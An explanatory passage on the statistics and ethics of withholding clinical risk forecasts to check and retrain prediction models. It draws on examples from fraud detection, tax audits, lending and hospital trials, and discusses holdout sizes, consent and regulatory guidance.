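Withholding a forecast raises a patient's risk by the amount the forecast would have changed the chance of a visit, multiplied by the amount a visit would have changed the risk. For a high-risk patient, this is 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. Withholding therefore does the most harm to the patients whom forecasts help most. It does no harm if nurses ignore the forecast or if visits don't work, but then the hospital has no reason to withhold anything.

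Withholding forecasts would do less harm at some hospitals. If nurses visit 30% of high-risk patients on their own judgement, hiding a high-risk patient's forecast adds 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 expected readmissions for that patient. If nurses are short of time, they may instead visit another high-risk patient they would otherwise have skipped. Total readmissions then hardly change, although the patient whose forecast is hidden runs the same extra risk. Comparing models can require fewer patients with methods that also use the outcomes of visited patients, such as nuisance parameter weighting. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) calls for deciding case by case, before anyone withholds a score, whether a hospital may impose any of this risk on patients.

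### Withholding some forecasts more often than others

Since low-risk cases cost so little, the hospital could withhold more of them. Suppose it wants the most precise estimate of an average score for a fixed number of extra readmissions. For each group, let w be its share of all patients, n the number withheld, σ the standard deviation of the score within the group and c the cost of a withheld case. The variance of the estimated average is the sum over groups of w²σ²/n. One more withheld patient lowers this by about w²σ²/n² and costs c. At the best allocation, the reduction per unit of cost is the same in every group, since otherwise the hospital could improve the estimate by moving some of its budget. This makes n proportional to wσ/√c, so

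withholding rate ∝ σ / √c.

For the overall readmission rate, σ is 0.49 in the high-risk group and 0.22 in the low-risk group, and the hospital should withhold low-risk forecasts about 3.8 times as often as high-risk ones. For the Brier score, it should withhold them 17 times as often. A high-risk patient adds either 0.16 or 0.36 to the total, but a low-risk patient adds 0.0025 if she stays well and 0.9025 if she returns. Low-risk scores therefore vary more, and withholding a low-risk forecast also causes fewer extra readmissions. The table compares three ways of choosing which forecasts to withhold, each causing 19 extra readmissions.

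| Withholding rates | High-risk withheld | Low-risk withheld | Interval for the high-risk rate | Interval for the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of everyone | 100 | 400 | ±9.6 points | ±0.016 |
| Best for the overall readmission rate | 87 | 1,318 | ±10.3 points | ±0.009 |
| Best for the Brier score | 54 | 3,690 | ±13.0 points | ±0.007 |

Withholding high-risk and low-risk forecasts at different rates distorts the sample, but weighting corrects this. At the rates that are best for the Brier score, the hospital withholds 2.7% of high-risk forecasts and 46% of low-risk ones. Because nearly all the withheld patients are low-risk, only 5.5% of them return to hospital. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the withholding rate counts each high-risk patient as about 37 patients and each low-risk one as about 2.2. The weighted return rate is 12%, which matches the true rate.

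But these rates leave the high-risk forecast almost unchecked. With 54 patients, a forecast ten points too high would usually go undetected. The more precise Brier score would not reveal the error either, because it adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected score of a high-risk patient but only 0.002 to the average over all patients, well inside the interval of ±0.007. A hospital should therefore first set a minimum number of withheld patients for each group it has to make a decision about, and use the formula only for the rest of the budget.

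Another drawback of unequal rates is that nurses could learn to take a blank screen as a sign of low risk. In the scheme that is best for the Brier score, only 1.4% of the patients with a hidden forecast are high-risk, compared with 20% of all patients. With equal rates, a blank screen gives no information about a patient's risk.

### Letting suspected fraud through

Payment companies can measure this cost in money. Stripe, which processes online payments, gives each payment a fraud score and blocks those with high scores, so it never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat, 2018), a talk by a Stripe manager, describes how the company deals with this problem.

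The first version lets through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked, and counts each one 20 times. In Manapat's invented example, the model gives 100,000 of a million payments a score above 50. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies 80,000 cases of fraud among the high-scoring payments. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments have low scores. The model therefore catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 cases, or 89%.

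The second version lets through many payments just above the cut-off and very few with the highest scores. Manapat imagines a risk team with a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately lets through, and argues for spending it where the model is least certain. Letting through a payment at a well-chosen cut-off also costs almost nothing on balance, because blocking it would cost about as much.

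Stripe then found that its rolling 90-day estimates fluctuated sharply. If it lets through one in 10,000 of the payments with a score of 100, a single such payment has a weight of 10,000 and moves the estimate when it enters or leaves the window. The formula above suggests reducing the rate more gradually as the score rises. If fraud costs the amount of the payment and all payments are the same size, a payment with a probability q of fraud should get through at a rate proportional to √(1 − q). A payment that is 50% likely to be fraudulent should get through only about seven times as often as one that is 99% likely to be.

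Stripe's method also requires a sensible unit for the random draw. A fraudster whose card is declined will try again, so the attempts are not independent. Manapat therefore recommends allowing or blocking the whole session.

### Random tax audits

In taxation, checking a forecast requires action rather than inaction. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, learns what a taxpayer owed by auditing her. It normally audits the returns that look most suspicious, but it also audits a random sample. It uses the results from that sample to estimate total unpaid tax and to update the formulas that select suspicious returns.

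The random audits are unpopular because many of the people audited have done nothing wrong. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, a House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for people's expenses in these audits after a congressional hearing in 1995 (*Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits*, 2024). The credit did not become law, and the IRS came under pressure to stop the audits instead. Without them, the IRS could not update its formulas for choosing whom to audit. The Taxpayer Advocate Service thinks that the IRS probably audited more compliant taxpayers and collected less money as a result.

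The IRS later revived the programme but has since cut it back. According to *Tax Gap* (GAO, 2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, the sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 14,000 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. Estimates for subgroups lose the most precision. The sample once included more than 2,500 claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500 a year. Other things being equal, this makes the interval for that group more than twice as wide.

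Recorded outcomes can also be wrong even when cases are selected at random. Auditors miss some unpaid tax, so the IRS uses a statistical adjustment that raises its estimate of tax lost to individuals' under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO found that the IRS had not investigated why the adjustment was so large.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, studied whether the same audits could both collect money and measure non-compliance. They worked with the IRS and used its random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the true result of every audit was known. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and then estimated the average under-reporting among all of them. Their own method, *adaptive bin sampling*, works as follows:

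1. Predict how much tax an audit of each return would recover.
2. Sort the returns into bins by predicted amount.
3. Draw bins at random, with high-risk bins more likely to come up, and pick a return at random from each bin drawn.
4. Weight every audited return by the inverse of its chance of selection.

| How the algorithm chose and estimated | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread between runs |
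|---|---|---|---|
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions only, model-based estimate | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Some audits random, model-based estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, weighted estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Adaptive bin sampling raised 7% less revenue than auditing only the highest predictions, but it almost eliminated the bias. The method can also guarantee each bin a minimum chance of selection, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme. Henderson and colleagues consider an estimate unacceptable for many public purposes if it isn't guaranteed to be unbiased.

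For a single year, though, the model-based estimate with some random audits is more accurate in the table. Its bias and spread together give a typical error of about 10%, compared with about 25% for adaptive bin sampling. The weighted estimate may still be preferable because its errors average out over several years, while the model-based estimate's bias may not, and because nobody knows how large that bias is outside a simulation.

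### Lending to applicants below the cut-off

A lender, which sees defaults only on the loans it makes, can approve a random share of the applicants it would normally refuse.

Suppose a loan earns $700 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if she defaults. An applicant with a 15% risk of default costs the lender an expected 0.15 × $6,000 − 0.85 × $700 = $305. Approving 400 such applicants costs $122,000 and measures their default rate to within 3.5 points. Applicants with a 60% risk cost $3,320 each, so approving 400 of them costs $1.3 million and measures their default rate less precisely, to within 4.8 points. The lender will probably test only the applicants just below its cut-off, which is enough to decide whether to move the cut-off slightly but provides little evidence about the accuracy of 60% forecasts. These calculations also exclude the harm that a default does to the borrower.

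### Holding out patients to retrain the model

Withheld cases can also be used to train the next version of a model, which avoids the yearly swings in forecasts and visits described earlier. Those swings come from retraining on ordinary records, which statisticians call *naive updating*. An abstract for a Stripe talk at the PyData conference says that new models trained only on unblocked payments would "forget" how to detect fraud. Manapat describes a company training a new model a year later with the same features and algorithm. The new model performs much worse, and people tend to blame fraudsters for adapting.

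*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) works out how many people should go without a risk score so that their data can be used to retrain it. Its main example is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. The version published in 2025 uses deliberately exaggerated numbers to show that naive updating, which retrains the score on patients whose care it has already influenced, can be worse than having no score. Because of the score, doctors give aspirin to women whose risk under normal care is 60%, and their risk falls to 2%. The retrained score rates these women at 2%, doctors stop worrying about them, and their risk rises to perhaps 70%.

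Let N be the number of people in one cycle of retraining and use, and n the number held out. Each person held out has an expected cost k₁, such as her risk of pre-eclampsia under normal care without a score. Everyone else has an expected cost k₂(n), which depends on how good a model the hospital can train on n people. The total is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that this total has a single lowest point, the *optimal holdout size*, under four assumptions:

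- k₁ does not depend on n. This fails if doctors learn the score's habits and apply them to people whose score is hidden.
- More training data always makes the score more useful.
- A score trained on enough people is better than no score, and one trained on too few is worse.
- Each additional person improves the score by less than the one before.

The optimum is where the benefit that one more held-out person gives up, k₁ − k₂(n), equals the improvement that her data brings to everyone else. If k₂(n) = b + a/n, where b is the cost with a perfect score, the best size is

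n = √(aN / (k₁ − b)).

For the hospital, k₁ is 12% and b is 8.2%. If a model trained on 1,000 patients leads to a readmission rate 0.4 percentage points higher than a perfect model would, a is 4. With 10,000 patients, the best holdout size is then about 1,026. The expected number of readmissions is 894, compared with 820 if every patient had a perfect forecast and 1,200 without forecasts. With a million patients, the best holdout size is about 10,260, because it grows with the square root of N. Large organisations can therefore hold out a much smaller share of their patients.

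### Why the cost of a holdout grows slowly

A second result concerns models that somebody has to keep updating because the true risks drift. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that the drift is continuous and not negligible, that the model's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, and that the harm to patients is proportional to this error. N is now the number of people per year. If an organisation holds out about N^(1/3) people at each update and updates about N^(1/3) times a year, three costs remain:

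- The held-out people go without a score. There are N^(1/3) × N^(1/3) = N^(2/3) of them.
- Limited training data leaves an error of about 1/N^(1/3) for each of N people, which again adds up to N^(2/3).
- The risks drift between updates by an amount proportional to 1/N^(1/3), with the same total.

The cost per year therefore grows as N^(2/3), so a population 1,000 times larger has about 100 times the cost. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the cost grows at least in proportion to N if the organisation never updates, updates naively, or uses any other method whose error does not approach zero as the amount of data grows. In their simulation, the cost of never updating rose as the risks drifted, and the cost of naive updating rose sharply. The cost with a holdout stayed low apart from a spike at each update.

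With a holdout, total harm grows more slowly than the population N only if updates become more frequent as N grows. On a fixed schedule, drift between updates harms a constant share of people, so total harm is also proportional to N. Even then, only the holdout method's total harm approaches that of an ideal method that sees undisturbed outcomes without leaving any decisions unmade.

The theorem also assumes that those alternatives always leave some error, which is its most important assumption about them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue separately that this error is practically unavoidable, because outcomes under the old score do not determine what would have happened without it. Their argument is convincing when nobody records the actions taken, but less so for a hospital that records every visit and most of the nurses' reasons. In that hospital, reweighting recovers the baseline risk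 without a holdout, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that other methods may cost less in such favourable settings.

### Ten thousand pregnancies

For the pre-eclampsia score, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a population of five million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score that doctors refit every five years, which makes N about 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest scores. The optimal holdout size is 10,271 women, or 2.6% of N, with a 90% interval from 8,103 to 12,438. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over five years is then about 8,172.

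By the paper's figures, there would be 8,800 to 9,400 cases if nobody had a score. This is a range because the paper gives two values for the risk without a score, 0.022 and 0.0235. By the same figures, hiding the scores of 10,271 women would cause roughly 17 to 33 more cases among them.

The exact size of the holdout matters little. A second algorithm, which makes fewer assumptions about how the score improves with more data, gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring above the estimated optimum, because harm rises slowly when the holdout is too large but can rise quickly when it is too small. The benefit of more training data is less certain, because the researchers did not have the score's original data and estimated the benefit from synthetic records. The text also gives the risk with aspirin as 63% of the untreated risk, while the formulas use 37%,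 so the calculation uses a larger effect for aspirin than the text describes.

### Checking a model without retraining it

The best size for training the next score is 10,271, but a hospital that only wants to check its current score should calculate the size differently. Every additional case makes a retrained score's forecasts a little better, whereas a check is useful only if its result changes a decision, such as whether to keep the model, correct it or stop visiting some group.

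The number of cases needed for a given precision also doesn't depend on population size, whereas the best number for retraining grows with its square root. Estimating a 40% rate to within 5 points takes 369 patients in a town or a whole country. The timing also differs, because in the theory the holdout comes from the period just before each refit, so that the new model learns from recent cases. If all 10,271 women came from the last year of the cycle, they would make up 13% of that year's pregnancies, and the hospital would have no withheld cases from the other four years with which to detect drift.

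A holdout chosen for retraining may also be large enough for a check. About 1,030 of the 10,271 women would be in the top tenth, where the paper's figures imply an untreated risk of about 6.7%. With that many women, the hospital could measure the group's rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. But it cannot use the same women to test the new model.

The hospital can decide how many cases to include in a check by comparing their cost with how much they might improve decisions. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) provides a method that measures a model's usefulness by its *net benefit*, the share of people it correctly selects for treatment minus a penalty for those it selects needlessly. The penalty for each needless treatment is z/(1 − z), where z is the risk above which treatment is worthwhile. With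 a threshold of 10%, nine needless treatments cancel out one useful one.

The *expected value of perfect information* is the average gain in net benefit from learning the truth before choosing between treating nobody, treating everybody and following the model. The *expected value of sample information* is the gain from a sample of a given size, and can never be larger. If the hospital already has some data, it can estimate the second value by simulation:

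1. Draw one possible true population that is consistent with the data so far.
2. Draw a new sample of the planned size from it and add this to the existing data.
3. Choose the option that looks best in the combined data, and note its true net benefit in that population.
4. Repeat many times, average the results and subtract the expected net benefit of the option that looks best today.

An earlier paper, *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022), applies the idea of perfect information to a model that predicts risk after a heart attack, with a treatment threshold of 2%. Using the model was the best choice on current evidence, but across all heart attacks in the United States, the remaining uncertainty was equivalent each year to missing 400 people who needed treatment, or treating 19,600 needlessly.

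These methods account only for uncertainty from sample size, and they include the benefit of a sample but not the harm of collecting it. A hospital that withholds forecasts has to subtract that harm. Suppose again that a visit is worth its cost only for patients with a baseline risk above 25%. A visit at that threshold prevents 0.125 readmissions, so the cost of a visit is equivalent to 0.125 readmissions. The hospital is 90% sure that its high-risk patients have a baseline risk of 40%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 15%. If it is 15%, each visit prevents 0.075 readmissions and wastes the equivalent of 0.05. Over three years and 5,400 visits, the waste would be equivalent to 270 readmissions, so a 10% chance of preventing it is worth 27.

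A hundred withheld patients would distinguish a risk of 40% from one of 15% almost perfectly. If the forecast is right, each withheld patient adds 0.18 readmissions on average but saves 0.9 visits, which are worth 0.1125 readmissions. Allowing for the 10% chance that the visits are wasteful, the net harm averages about 0.056 readmissions per patient, or about 6 for the whole check. Another 269 patients would narrow the interval to 5 points and add the equivalent of about 15 more readmissions, but the hospital would already know from the first hundred whether to keep visiting.

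### Stopping early

The hospital may not need even a hundred patients if it looks at the results as they arrive. As with monthly checks for drift, it needs a method that allows for repeated looks, such as the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. To decide between a readmission risk of 40% and one of 25%, the hospital keeps a running total. Each readmission adds log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each patient who stays well subtracts 0.22. If the total reaches 2.94, the hospital stops and accepts 40%. If it falls to −2.94, the hospital stops and accepts 25%. The probability of accepting 25% when the risk is 40% is then about 5%, as is the probability of the opposite error.

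A test with a fixed sample needs about 100 patients for the same error rates. The sequential test needs about 50 on average if either figure is correct, so with 100 withheld high-risk patients a year, it takes about six months instead of twelve. If the true risk is between the two figures, at about 32%, the sequential test needs about 83 patients on average and occasionally far more, so the hospital should also set a maximum sample size in advance.

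Outcomes arrive 30 days late, so by the time the test ends, the hospital will have withheld about eight more high-risk forecasts than it needed to. A test that stops early also tends to exaggerate the result, because it is most likely to stop when chance has pushed the observed rate away from the option it rejects. The result is reliable for choosing between 40% and 25%, but the observed rate is a biased estimate of the risk. After the test stops, the hospital should still withhold a small random share of forecasts to detect drift.

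### When no affordable sample would help

Some forecasts are not worth checking this way. Suppose 20 patients a year have a rare heart condition and the model gives each a 30% risk of readmission. Measuring their readmission rate to within 5 percentage points takes 323 patients, which means hiding every one of these forecasts for 16 years, and the hospital will have replaced the model by then. The possible gain is also small. If their true risk were 20%, each visit would prevent 0.10 readmissions and cost the equivalent of 0.125, so visiting all 20 would waste the equivalent of only half a readmission a year, which is the most that even perfect information could save.

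The same calculation rules out a check whose result the hospital would ignore. If the hospital would visit these patients whatever their rate, because a regulation requires it or the visits serve another purpose, withholding a forecast has a drawback and no benefit for that decision. The hospital can record the forecast as unchecked, or pool its cases with those of other hospitals. Thirty hospitals of the same size using the same model would together see 600 such patients a year, and could collect the 323 by withholding just over half of that year's forecasts.

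## When withholding is permissible

Withholding forecasts to check their accuracy can prevent more harm than it causes and still be unfair to the patients involved. A patient whose forecast the hospital withholds loses a warning that might have led a nurse to visit her at home. Most of the benefit goes to patients discharged later, and usually nobody has asked for her consent.

### The case for withholding

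In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Louis Chislett and colleagues argue that hospitals generally need to withhold a risk score in some cases to keep it accurate. Otherwise, developers usually have to choose between naive updating and letting the score go out of date. Either way, the harm grows without limit as more patients get wrong scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues conclude that it is often unethical not to withhold, because withholding confines the harm to a small group while the alternatives spread it across the whole population.

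The running example supports withholding some forecasts. When the hospital retrained on ordinary records, the readmission rate among high-risk patients swung between 22% and 38% from year to year, averaging 30%. If it withholds 5% of forecasts at random and this keeps the rest accurate, a high-risk patient who does not yet know whether her forecast will be withheld has a 22.9% chance of returning. She would therefore be wise to choose a hospital that withholds forecasts. This argument has a gap, though, because the withheld cases improve only later patients' forecasts. She benefits only if earlier patients took the same risk, and the first group gets nothing in return.

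Chislett and colleagues add that patients whose scores are withheld can still receive every treatment available to other patients. Their doctors can examine them, judge their risk and refer them as before.

### The case against

A doctor's duty is to her individual patient, and Chislett and colleagues accept that this duty obliges her to consider an accurate score if one is available. A regulator may look at the whole population and prefer the policy that produces the best scores, but a patient expects her own doctor to act in her interest.

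Withholding a score also raises the problem of consent. British hospitals do not necessarily need a patient's consent to train a model on her records or to use one in her care, but withholding a score goes further because it may deny her useful information in order to benefit other people. It may also compromise the doctor's honesty, since a patient who has never heard of the draw may reasonably assume that her doctor has seen every score the hospital can compute.

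Clinical trials also impose risks for the sake of later patients. The usual justification is *clinical equipoise*, genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. If experts do not know whether a drug works, a patient who gets the placebo misses nothing known to help. Chislett and colleagues doubt that this can justify withholding scores for long, because the uncertainty ends once a hospital has shown that its scores improve care. If the scores do not improve care, the hospital has no reason to use them.

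### Doubt about the forecast and doubt about the action

Equipoise concerns whether the patient is better off with the forecast, so it is not enough that the hospital is withholding forecasts to find out whether 40% is right. The patient may be better off with the forecast even if it is wrong. A home visit that halves the risk of readmission and has no side effects helps her whether her risk is 15% or 40%. The hospital needs to know which figure is right because its nurses could be visiting somebody else, but that does not give the patient a reason to let her forecast be withheld at random.

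Withholding a forecast may satisfy equipoise when the treatment has side effects and experts disagree about the patients' risk. Suppose a drug halves the risk of readmission but causes harm as serious as a readmission in 10% of the people who take it. Treating 100 patients with a 40% risk prevents 20 readmissions and harms 10 people, but if their risk is 15%, it prevents only 7.5 and still harms 10. Experts who disagree about which risk is correct would therefore also disagree about whether to prescribe the drug.

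Hospitals often do not know whether acting on a forecast helps. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or readmission (Shroff, 2026, *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*). Chislett and colleagues allow that equipoise may exist when a hospital first uses a model, until somebody establishes that it works. Evidently, nobody has yet established this for most devices. In such cases, a hospital can withhold some forecasts at random to learn both how accurate they are and whether acting on them helps. But if the results show that the forecasts help, the hospital can no longer use equipoise to justify continuing to withhold 5% of them to detect drift. It then has to justify the practice by its benefit to other patients.

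The same distinction limits the arguments for withholding. Inaccurate scores harm patients only where accurate ones would have helped them, so the warning that everyone will otherwise get worse scores is strongest where withholding a score also does the most harm. The argument that patients without a score can still get treatment depends on what doctors would do unprompted. It is reasonable for a family doctor who knows her patients well. In the running example, however, nurses visit only because of a forecast, so withholding the score cuts a high-risk patient's chance of a visit from 90% to zero. She still has a right to a visit, but that helps her little if nobody thinks of offering one. A hospital that withholds the visit itself cannot use this argument.

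Objections about consent and honesty remain even if the forecast turns out to be useless. A patient may want to know that a lottery affected her care, whether or not it harmed her.

### Random patients, whole sites or volunteers

Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to choose whose scores to withhold.

| | Fairness | Consent | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at random | Favours no group, but neighbours on a ward get different care | None from individuals | None from selection |
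| Whole sites at random | Same care within a site, but a "postcode lottery" between sites | None from individuals | Possible if the chosen sites are unusual |
| Volunteers | Groups that volunteer more bear more of the harm | Yes, and patients can withdraw | Likely |

Asking for volunteers can make the check misleading, even though it seems the obvious way to respect patients. Suppose again that half of the high-risk patients live alone and have a 50% risk of readmission, while the others live with somebody and have a 30% risk. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second volunteer, the volunteers' readmission rate is 35%, and a correct forecast of 40% looks five points too high. Researchers can balance the sample on recorded features, but the records may not show who lives alone. A hospital that is short of volunteers may also pressure people who find it hard to refuse, and members of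 an under-represented group may feel they ought to take part for the group's sake.

When a hospital withholds scores from whole sites rather than from individual patients, every doctor at a site without scores can do her best for each patient with all the information she has, and no patient sees the person in the next bed get a score that she was refused. However, the hospital's estimates are less precise, as the earlier example of nursing teams showed.

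As a compromise, a hospital could draw patients at random, announce publicly that it does this, and let anyone opt out beforehand. If 5% of high-risk patients opt out and their average risk is 60%, the average among the rest is 38.9%, about one point below the average for the whole group. The bias would be much larger if a third opted out. An opt-out is weaker than consent, because many people will never read the notice, but it partly answers the objection about honesty with a small loss of accuracy.

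### The ruling at Michigan

The University of Michigan's institutional review board, which vets research on people, considered the trial of follow-up phone calls described earlier. According to Chen and colleagues, the board classed the trial as quality improvement, exempt from the rules on human subjects research, and waived patient consent. The stated reason was that the trial randomised an intervention the medical centre already used.

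This decision is a useful precedent for hospitals that want to run a similar check, but it covers only one trial under American rules. It relies on the intervention already being in use, which means that the intervention carries few unknown dangers for patients who get it, but also that patients in the control group might otherwise have had it. The decision is easier to defend because a lottery for calls keeps the calling team as busy as before, so a call that one patient misses can go to another. Nobody had shown that the calls worked at this hospital either, and the trial's results left that in doubt. Neither defense would apply to a hospital that hid 5% of its forecasts and left the nurses idle, after a trial had shown that visits halve readmissions.

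### When one person's loss rules out a check

The formula for the best holdout size assumes that going without a score does each patient a finite amount of harm, k₁. As this harm increases, all else equal, the best size shrinks. In the hospital example, a hundredfold increase in harm would reduce the best size from 1,026 patients to 103. If the harm is infinite, the harm from withholding even one score outweighs any benefit to others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in such settings a hospital must give every patient a score, even though the score will be worse.

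Severity alone does not lead to this result. If readmission became a hundred times worse for everybody, inaccurate forecasts would also do a hundred times as much harm, and the best size would still be 1,026. Treating a harm as infinite expresses a moral judgement that a hospital may not knowingly expose one patient to grave danger to protect any number of others. People who reject that judgement will want to compare the numbers even when lives are at stake.

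Chislett and colleagues contrast SPARRA, the Scottish score for emergency admissions, with the Epic Sepsis Model. SPARRA covers the coming year, and family doctors combine it with much else they know, so withholding it probably does little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimate of a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff, who may have only minutes to save the patient's life. Wrong scores are also more dangerous in this setting, but Chislett and colleagues still call withholding the scores a gross violation of research ethics. They do not think consent would help, because patients this ill cannot give it freely.

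Their verdict on sepsis assumes that the alerts help, and it is hard to dispute if they do. But if nobody knows whether they help, refusing to test them also puts patients at risk, because false alarms take staff away from other patients.

The patients in the running example fall between these cases. A low-risk patient whose forecast is withheld is 0.25 percentage points more likely to return to hospital, an increase most people would probably accept for the sake of better forecasts. A high-risk patient is 18 percentage points more likely to return. Once the hospital knows this, it would struggle to justify withholding her forecast without asking her, and should look for a less harmful design.

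### A silent period before launch

A hospital can run a new system for some months without showing anyone its forecasts. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines a silent trial as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect care. Approval for a silent trial is usually easier to get. Hospitals in the study *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* hid an AI system's findings from radiologists and other clinicians, which allowed their governance teams to approve the work as a service evaluation. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*, such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review in the United States.

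If the hospital in the running example ran the system silently for three months, it would have about 500 high-risk patients and could measure their readmission rate to within 4.3 points. Nobody would lose a forecast that the hospital was already using. But if the system works, the three-month delay would allow about 95 readmissions that the forecasts would have prevented, five times as many as withholding 5% of forecasts for a year would cause. The silent period is easier to defend mainly because the hospital does not yet know that the forecasts help. Even then, the system may flag a patient in danger whom staff have missed. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent deployment complicates both equipoise and consent.

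A silent period cannot detect drift after launch or show whether acting on the forecasts helps. Sometimes it does not even give a clean measure of accuracy. *The silent trial* tested a model for obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes the kidney swell, and counted patients as having the condition if they had surgery. The outcome therefore depended partly on surgeons' judgement and patients' preferences, even though nobody acted on the model. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a global review, led by the university's researchers, that found no clear guidelines for silent trials and huge variation in how hospitals run them.

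### Lotteries for scarce visits

If nurses have time to visit only 1,800 of the 2,000 high-risk patients, 200 will go without a visit whatever the hospital does. Choosing those 200 by lottery gives the hospital a random sample without cancelling any visits, and a lottery is a familiar way to share something scarce among people with equal claims.

Some patients may have a stronger claim to a visit than others, however. In the earlier example, where nurses skipped healthier patients, those patients had a 25% risk, and 425 high-risk patients returned to hospital. If a lottery overrode the nurses' judgement, 440 would return, 15 more, because some visits would go to people who needed them less. The hospital could reduce this increase by visiting the patients whom nurses worry about most and drawing lots among the others, but the check would then cover only the others. The lottery would also end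 if the hospital hired enough nurses to visit everyone.

### Brief delays

Delaying a forecast does less harm than withholding it for good. Suppose a quarter of readmissions happen in the first week, so a patient with a 40% risk over 30 days has a 10% risk over seven. If the hospital delays 100 high-risk forecasts by a week and nurses then visit as usual, it causes about 4.5 extra readmissions instead of 18. But it observes only the first week without visits, and a forecast that is right about that week could still be badly wrong about the rest of the month.

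A trial can also delay AI forecasts for whole hospitals. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which four Korean hospitals adopted AI warnings of cardiac arrest one at a time, in random order, over a year. Researchers have also used this design, called a *stepped wedge*, for an emergency-admission model in Welsh primary care. The Korean patients did not consent individually. Each hospital kept its conventional early warning scores until its turn came, because the researchers thought that withholding this standard monitoring would violate equipoise.

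This trial is easier to defend than withholding an established sepsis alert, even though cardiac arrest is at least as urgent as sepsis. None of the four hospitals had used the system before, and earlier evidence on similar warnings was mixed. Kim and colleagues cite one randomised trial in which displaying patients' risk did not improve outcomes and another in which a warning system reduced deaths. A non-randomised study of their own system had found 35% fewer deaths in hospital. The delay would be hard to accept if the system were known to have caused that reduction, but such a study cannot rule out other causes.

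The main analysis compares patients whose scores crossed the alert threshold before and after each hospital adopted the system. The alerts could not have influenced outcomes for patients seen before adoption, so researchers could use those outcomes to check accuracy under conventional monitoring. They could no longer collect such outcomes once the last hospital adopted the system. Results are due in 2027 and will not show whether the forecasts are still accurate by then.

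### Low-stakes cases and emergency overrides

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find withholding more acceptable for conditions such as tooth decay or minor sexually transmitted infections, which are not life-threatening and are often found in ordinary care anyway. A hospital could likewise withhold only its low-risk forecasts. This would show whether its 5% forecasts are accurate, but not whether the 40% forecasts that lead it to send nurses are.

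An emergency override lets staff see a withheld forecast when they fear for a patient. It makes the design much easier to defend but biases the result, because staff use it for the sickest patients. Suppose staff override 10 of 100 withheld high-risk forecasts, for patients whose risk of returning without a visit averages 80%, and all 10 get a visit that halves the risk. Four of them return, along with 32 of the other 90, so the overall rate is 36% instead of the 40% expected without overrides. Excluding the 10 does not remove the bias, since 32 of 90 is also about 36%. A sound analysis allows for any number of the 10, from none to all, returning without a visit, which gives a range of 32% to 42% before sampling error. The width of the range equals the share of forecasts overridden, so rare overrides add little uncertainty.

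If staff can define an emergency in advance, for example as very low blood pressure at discharge, the hospital can exempt patients who meet the definition before the draw. The check is then unbiased for everyone else, but the exempt patients' forecasts go untested. Somebody also needs the power to stop the whole scheme. Similarly, Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, thinks health systems should settle who has the authority to intervene before they introduce an AI tool, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).

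### What American regulators ask for

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices says that manufacturers should generally have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The guidance is still a draft, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

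FDA is still collecting ideas about how to monitor AI devices. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), it asked the public which measures, data sources and warning signs they use, and how users' behaviour affects performance. It did not mention withheld forecasts and said it was not proposing any policy. In August, FDA (2026) asked for views on generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after launch. In November, Schabacker said that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use and was looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable.

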